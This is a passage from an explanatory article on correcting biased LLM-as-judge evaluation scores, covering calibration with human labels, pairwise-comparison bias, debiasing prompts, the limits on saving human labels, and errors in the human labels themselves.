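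The method does have an advantage when the calibration labels come from other answers. Suppose a developer has an old calibration set, collected to study the judge's mistakes, in which half the answers are wrong. The judge accepts 60% of the set, which is 10 points too high. A simpler correction, used in prediction-powered inference, would subtract those 10 points from A's score of 78% and give 68%. The formula with q1 and q0 still gives 80%, because it uses the old labels only to estimate how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, not how common each kind is.

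Lee and colleagues also tried the method on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini judging six models from 2023. They calibrated it on a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons. The correction brought the average error in every model's win rate close to zero, but the confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to separate neighbouring models on most leaderboards.

### Deciding whether a model passes

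A developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapt the correction to this question in *Noisy but Valid*. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of sound answers. The judge would then flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). To pass, a model's flag rate must be below 30% by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

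With 100 human labels, 10,000 verdicts and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is about 5 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 25% of its answers. A 25% flag rate corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, a model with a failure rate just above 24% could pass. Feng and colleagues call the difference between these two rates the "oracle gap", and found it in tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses. With the 100 human labels alone, the model would need an observed failure rate below about 18%, so this fairly good judge improves the test only slightly.

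Choosing carefully which items people label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 candidate subsets of items and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to that on the full set. People then label only that subset. This took 32.5% fewer labels than random selection for the same average error. The method relies on the judge's agreement with other models to indicate which items are typical, and it doesn't estimate q1 or q0.

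### One correction for two models

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the test answers as on the calibration set. This assumption can fail when a developer uses one calibration set for several models. Suppose model B is right 76% of the time, but its answers, including the wrong ones, are more persuasive than model A's. The judge accepts 95% of B's correct answers and rejects only 50% of its wrong ones.

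| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.95 and 0.5 |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 78% | 84.2% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80% | 90.3% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 80% | 76% |

Model A is better than model B by 4 points, but the judge's scores put B ahead by 6.2 points. Applying the correction for A to both models increases B's false lead to 10.3 points.

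Applying the same correction to every model cannot fix a wrong ranking. With fixed q1 and q0, the correction subtracts the same amount from every score and divides by the same positive number, so the order stays the same. To correct a ranking, the developer has to estimate error rates for each model separately. At 200 labels per model, ten models would need 2,000 labels. A model trained on the judge's scores after its labels are collected would need new labels.

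Lee and colleagues propose, as future work, estimating separate error rates for different groups of answers, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a similar extension for judges whose accuracy varies across outputs. Grouping by length would correct B's score only if B's wrong answers were no more persuasive than A's wrong answers of the same length.

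### Why comparisons can't reveal a judge's taste

Many leaderboards have no right answers to calibrate against, only choices between two responses. Xu and colleagues, who used padded answers to show that GPT-4o-mini favors authoritative wording, prove that a judge's verdicts on such comparisons are not enough on their own to estimate how much it overrates elaborate answers.

They start from the Bradley–Terry model and add a term for the judge's taste and another for position:

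P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB + c(xA − xB) + k)))

Here r is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and k is its preference for the response shown first, in this case A. Now take any number δ, replace every quality r with r + δx, and replace c with c − δ. The part of the formula that depends on quality and taste becomes

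(rA + δxA) − (rB + δxB) + (c − δ)(xA − xB) = rA − rB + c(xA − xB)

Every δ cancels, so every predicted verdict is the same as before, although the qualities have changed. The two egg answers show how much this matters. Suppose the judge has no position bias and chooses the elaborate answer B over the plain answer A 73% of the time. At least two explanations fit:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Taste for elaboration | Chance that B wins |
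|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is better and the judge has no bias | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 73% |
| A is better and the judge overrates elaboration | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 73% |

Comparing A and B with other answers doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. A plain answer has the same quality under both. An elaborate answer's quality is 1.5 lower under the explanation with bias, but so is B's, so the difference between them stays the same.

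Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. They fixed the taste c at various values and, for each, fitted the qualities that made the verdicts most probable. The verdicts were equally probable at every value of c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders, however, reveals position bias.

Statistical software will still return a single value for c if the developer adds a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before seeing the data. In Xu and colleagues' set-up, the usual prior amounts to assuming that quality is unrelated to elaboration. If elaborate answers seem better by 1.2 units on average, the fit attributes almost all of the 1.2 to the judge's taste, whether or not those answers really are better. Length-controlled scoring can separate the judge's taste from quality only because it assumes that all of a model's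 answers, long or short, have the same quality. Comparisons alone also can't separate favouritism from quality when x records whether an answer came from the judge's own model family.

### Where this kind of correction helped and where it hurt

Xu and colleagues built answers about the Moon from true and false statements, then padded a random half of the answers with empty but authoritative-sounding clauses. This made quality unrelated to elaboration, consistent with the assumption in the prior. They measured how many of the five best answers out of 30 each judge's ranking recovered, with and without the correction. They also tried the correction on three existing datasets, using length in place of elaboration. On LLMBar, they tested pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately appealing. The table gives the share of top answers recovered, except for LLMBar, where it gives agreement with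 human labels.

| Test | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Moon answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Moon answers, GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moon answers, GPT-5.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moon answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| SummEval, news summaries | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Five inexpensive judges gained between 0.20 and 0.32 from the correction on the Moon answers, but only two had enough data for the gain to be statistically clear. Most of the stronger judges already recovered all five top answers, so they had no room to improve. Haiku, which slightly preferred plain answers, did a little worse after the correction.

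The correction hurt on SummEval because the human raters there gave longer summaries higher scores, so removing the effect of length also removed some real differences in quality. It also hurt on Nectar, but Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, so the correction may only have removed a preference that GPT-4 also has. The researchers used human labels to fit the correction on LLMBar, so the gain there doesn't show that it works without labels. In their simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings. A developer can't look up the threshold for a new task, and can't measure the correlation without labels.

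### Trusted labels and paired renderings

One safeguard is to collect a few trusted comparisons and correct for length only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers, 6,000 times for each number of comparisons. With ten or more comparisons, the rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. Because the tests reused the same 60 sets, the true rate of this mistake could still be as high as 6%.

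The rule often left the correction off when it would have helped. With 40 trusted labels, it switched the correction on in only 59% of the cases where elaboration was irrelevant to quality. The rankings recovered 76% of the top answers under the rule, compared with 61% when the correction was always off and 85% when it was always on. Xu and colleagues allow the trusted labels to come from a stronger judge, which is cheaper than paying people but risks treating a preference that both judges share as correct.

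The other solution is to show the judge a plain and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so r cancels and only the judge's taste and position bias remain. Suppose a judge with no position bias compares plain and elaborate versions of the same egg instructions in both orders. If it picks the elaborate version 82% of the time, c is log(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5, and answer A was better in the table of explanations. If it picks each version half the time, c is zero and B was better.

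In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this design made the data informative about c. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst values they tried differed by 172.7. A difference of one means the data are about 2.7 times as probable under the better value. When they treated the same verdicts as if they concerned 80 unrelated answers, the difference fell to zero.

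Paired renderings work only if the two versions are equally good. That was easy to arrange with empty clauses about the Moon, but most real additions have some content. People would have to confirm that the versions are equivalent, though they would judge far fewer items than if they labelled every comparison.

### When debiasing removes real differences

A developer can also try to remove a bias by telling the judge to ignore whatever triggers it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this on citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with source labels 85.8% of the time. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed this preference.

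The researchers then used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a necessary step in the reasoning. Two annotators independently preferred the complete answer without citations in 91 pairs. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. With a prompt to put correctness first, Claude chose it 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and nearly all their other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties when the substance matched, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer 2.0% of the time.

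The strictest prompt was a stress test, and a tie is somewhat defensible when a judge is told to put correctness first and both conclusions are correct. But a developer could easily miss the damage from the new prompt by testing it only on pairs where one answer was plainly wrong, because the judges still picked the correct answer in those pairs at least 93% of the time.

Counting ties would not reveal the problem either. A tie is correct when two answers differ only in their citations, and reasonable when people also find the answers hard to choose between. Zhao and colleagues could identify the harmful ties only because people had already confirmed that one answer was better.

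Such ties make a ranking less precise. Suppose model X has the better answer on 60 of 100 prompts and model Y on the other 40, and a new instruction turns 80% of each model's wins into ties. With ties counted as half a win, X's win rate falls from 60% to 52%, and detecting its lead takes about five times as many prompts.

Splitting the judgment into two calls recovered most of the lost verdicts. In the first call, a model rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, reasoning and unsupported claims, leaving out the source labels. In the second, the judge compared the records and chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time. The two calls cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call. The records explicitly list missing support, so much of the judging may happen in the first call.

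### The limit on saving labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyses an estimate that mixes the average human label with a judge's score corrected on the same labelled answers. The judge gets more weight when its verdicts correlate more closely with the human labels, so with the best weight the estimate is never less precise than human labels alone. If the correlation is ρ and the judge's verdicts are unlimited, the same precision requires a fraction ρ² fewer human labels.

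For model A and its judge, ρ² is about 0.34, so adding the judge to 200 random human labels narrows the margin from 5.5 points to 4.5, as much as about 100 more labels would. The correction with q1 and q0 had a margin of 8.5 points because it ignored the share of correct answers among the labels, which it must do to be able to use labels from other answers.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's rate of agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's success rate, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof applies to scores with two values, such as right and wrong, and to labels on a random sample of answers. It covers every method that gives an unbiased estimate and treats the judge as a black box.

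Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge makes 100 mistakes in marking its answers. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by about 44%. If the judge made more mistakes than the model did, its rejections would identify the model's errors even less reliably.

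The actual savings are usually smaller. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, they stayed below half for all six models. On MMLU, they exceeded half only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly, but they stayed below half when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

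A judge that often agrees with human labels may not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random. The judge would agree with human labels on about 90.5% of the answers, and its acceptance rate would match the model's accuracy on average, but its verdicts wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. The developer would need as many human labels to confirm that the judge's average could be trusted as to measure the model's accuracy without the judge.

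A weaker judge can also reverse a ranking completely. Suppose the judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and each new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers is marked as a mistake, so the best model ranks last.

The limit on how many labels a judge can save is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, a more general version of the proof shows that it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce the labels needed to a quarter. Such a judge is most plausible when its prompt includes a reference answer. Judges can also save many labels when a developer uses a much stronger model to judge small, cheap ones. Dividing the questions into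 groups and sampling from each can help too, but Dorner and colleagues found that for the strongest models this rarely saved more than half the labels either.

### When the human label is wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which becomes risky when models are as good as the people writing the answers. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts in each area. They avoided using a judge model, since it would add errors of its own, and asked for numerical answers that they could check against the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched Astra's answers.

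Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Faculty members and graduate researchers examined apparent mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol on six physics benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, which drew on public sources, they traced 148 of 152 apparent mistakes to the benchmark or its grading method and four to the model. Some of the 148 came from simple grading scripts, including one that gave no credit for a correct formula written in a different form. Faulty questions and solutions were also common. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, the experts had to repair 29 of 50 problems and drop another.

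Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. Part of the rise comes from removing questions, which shrank the set from 202 to 116. In this set, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions that Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any on which Sol's answer matched a wrong solution.

Errors in the human labels carry over into the corrected score. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge marks every answer correctly, but people mistakenly label 30 of the correct answers as wrong. The human labels then contain 80 wrong answers, of which the judge rejects only 50, so its specificity appears to be 0.625 and its sensitivity appears to be 1. The formula changes the judge's accurate score of 95% to (0.95 + 0.625 − 1)/0.625, or 92%, which is the score according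 to the mistaken labels.

Before correcting a strong judge, a developer should have experts recheck the answers where the judge and the human labels disagree, without telling them which verdict is the judge's. The experts should also recheck a random sample of the answers where the two agree, because a person and a judge can accept the same persuasive mistake.
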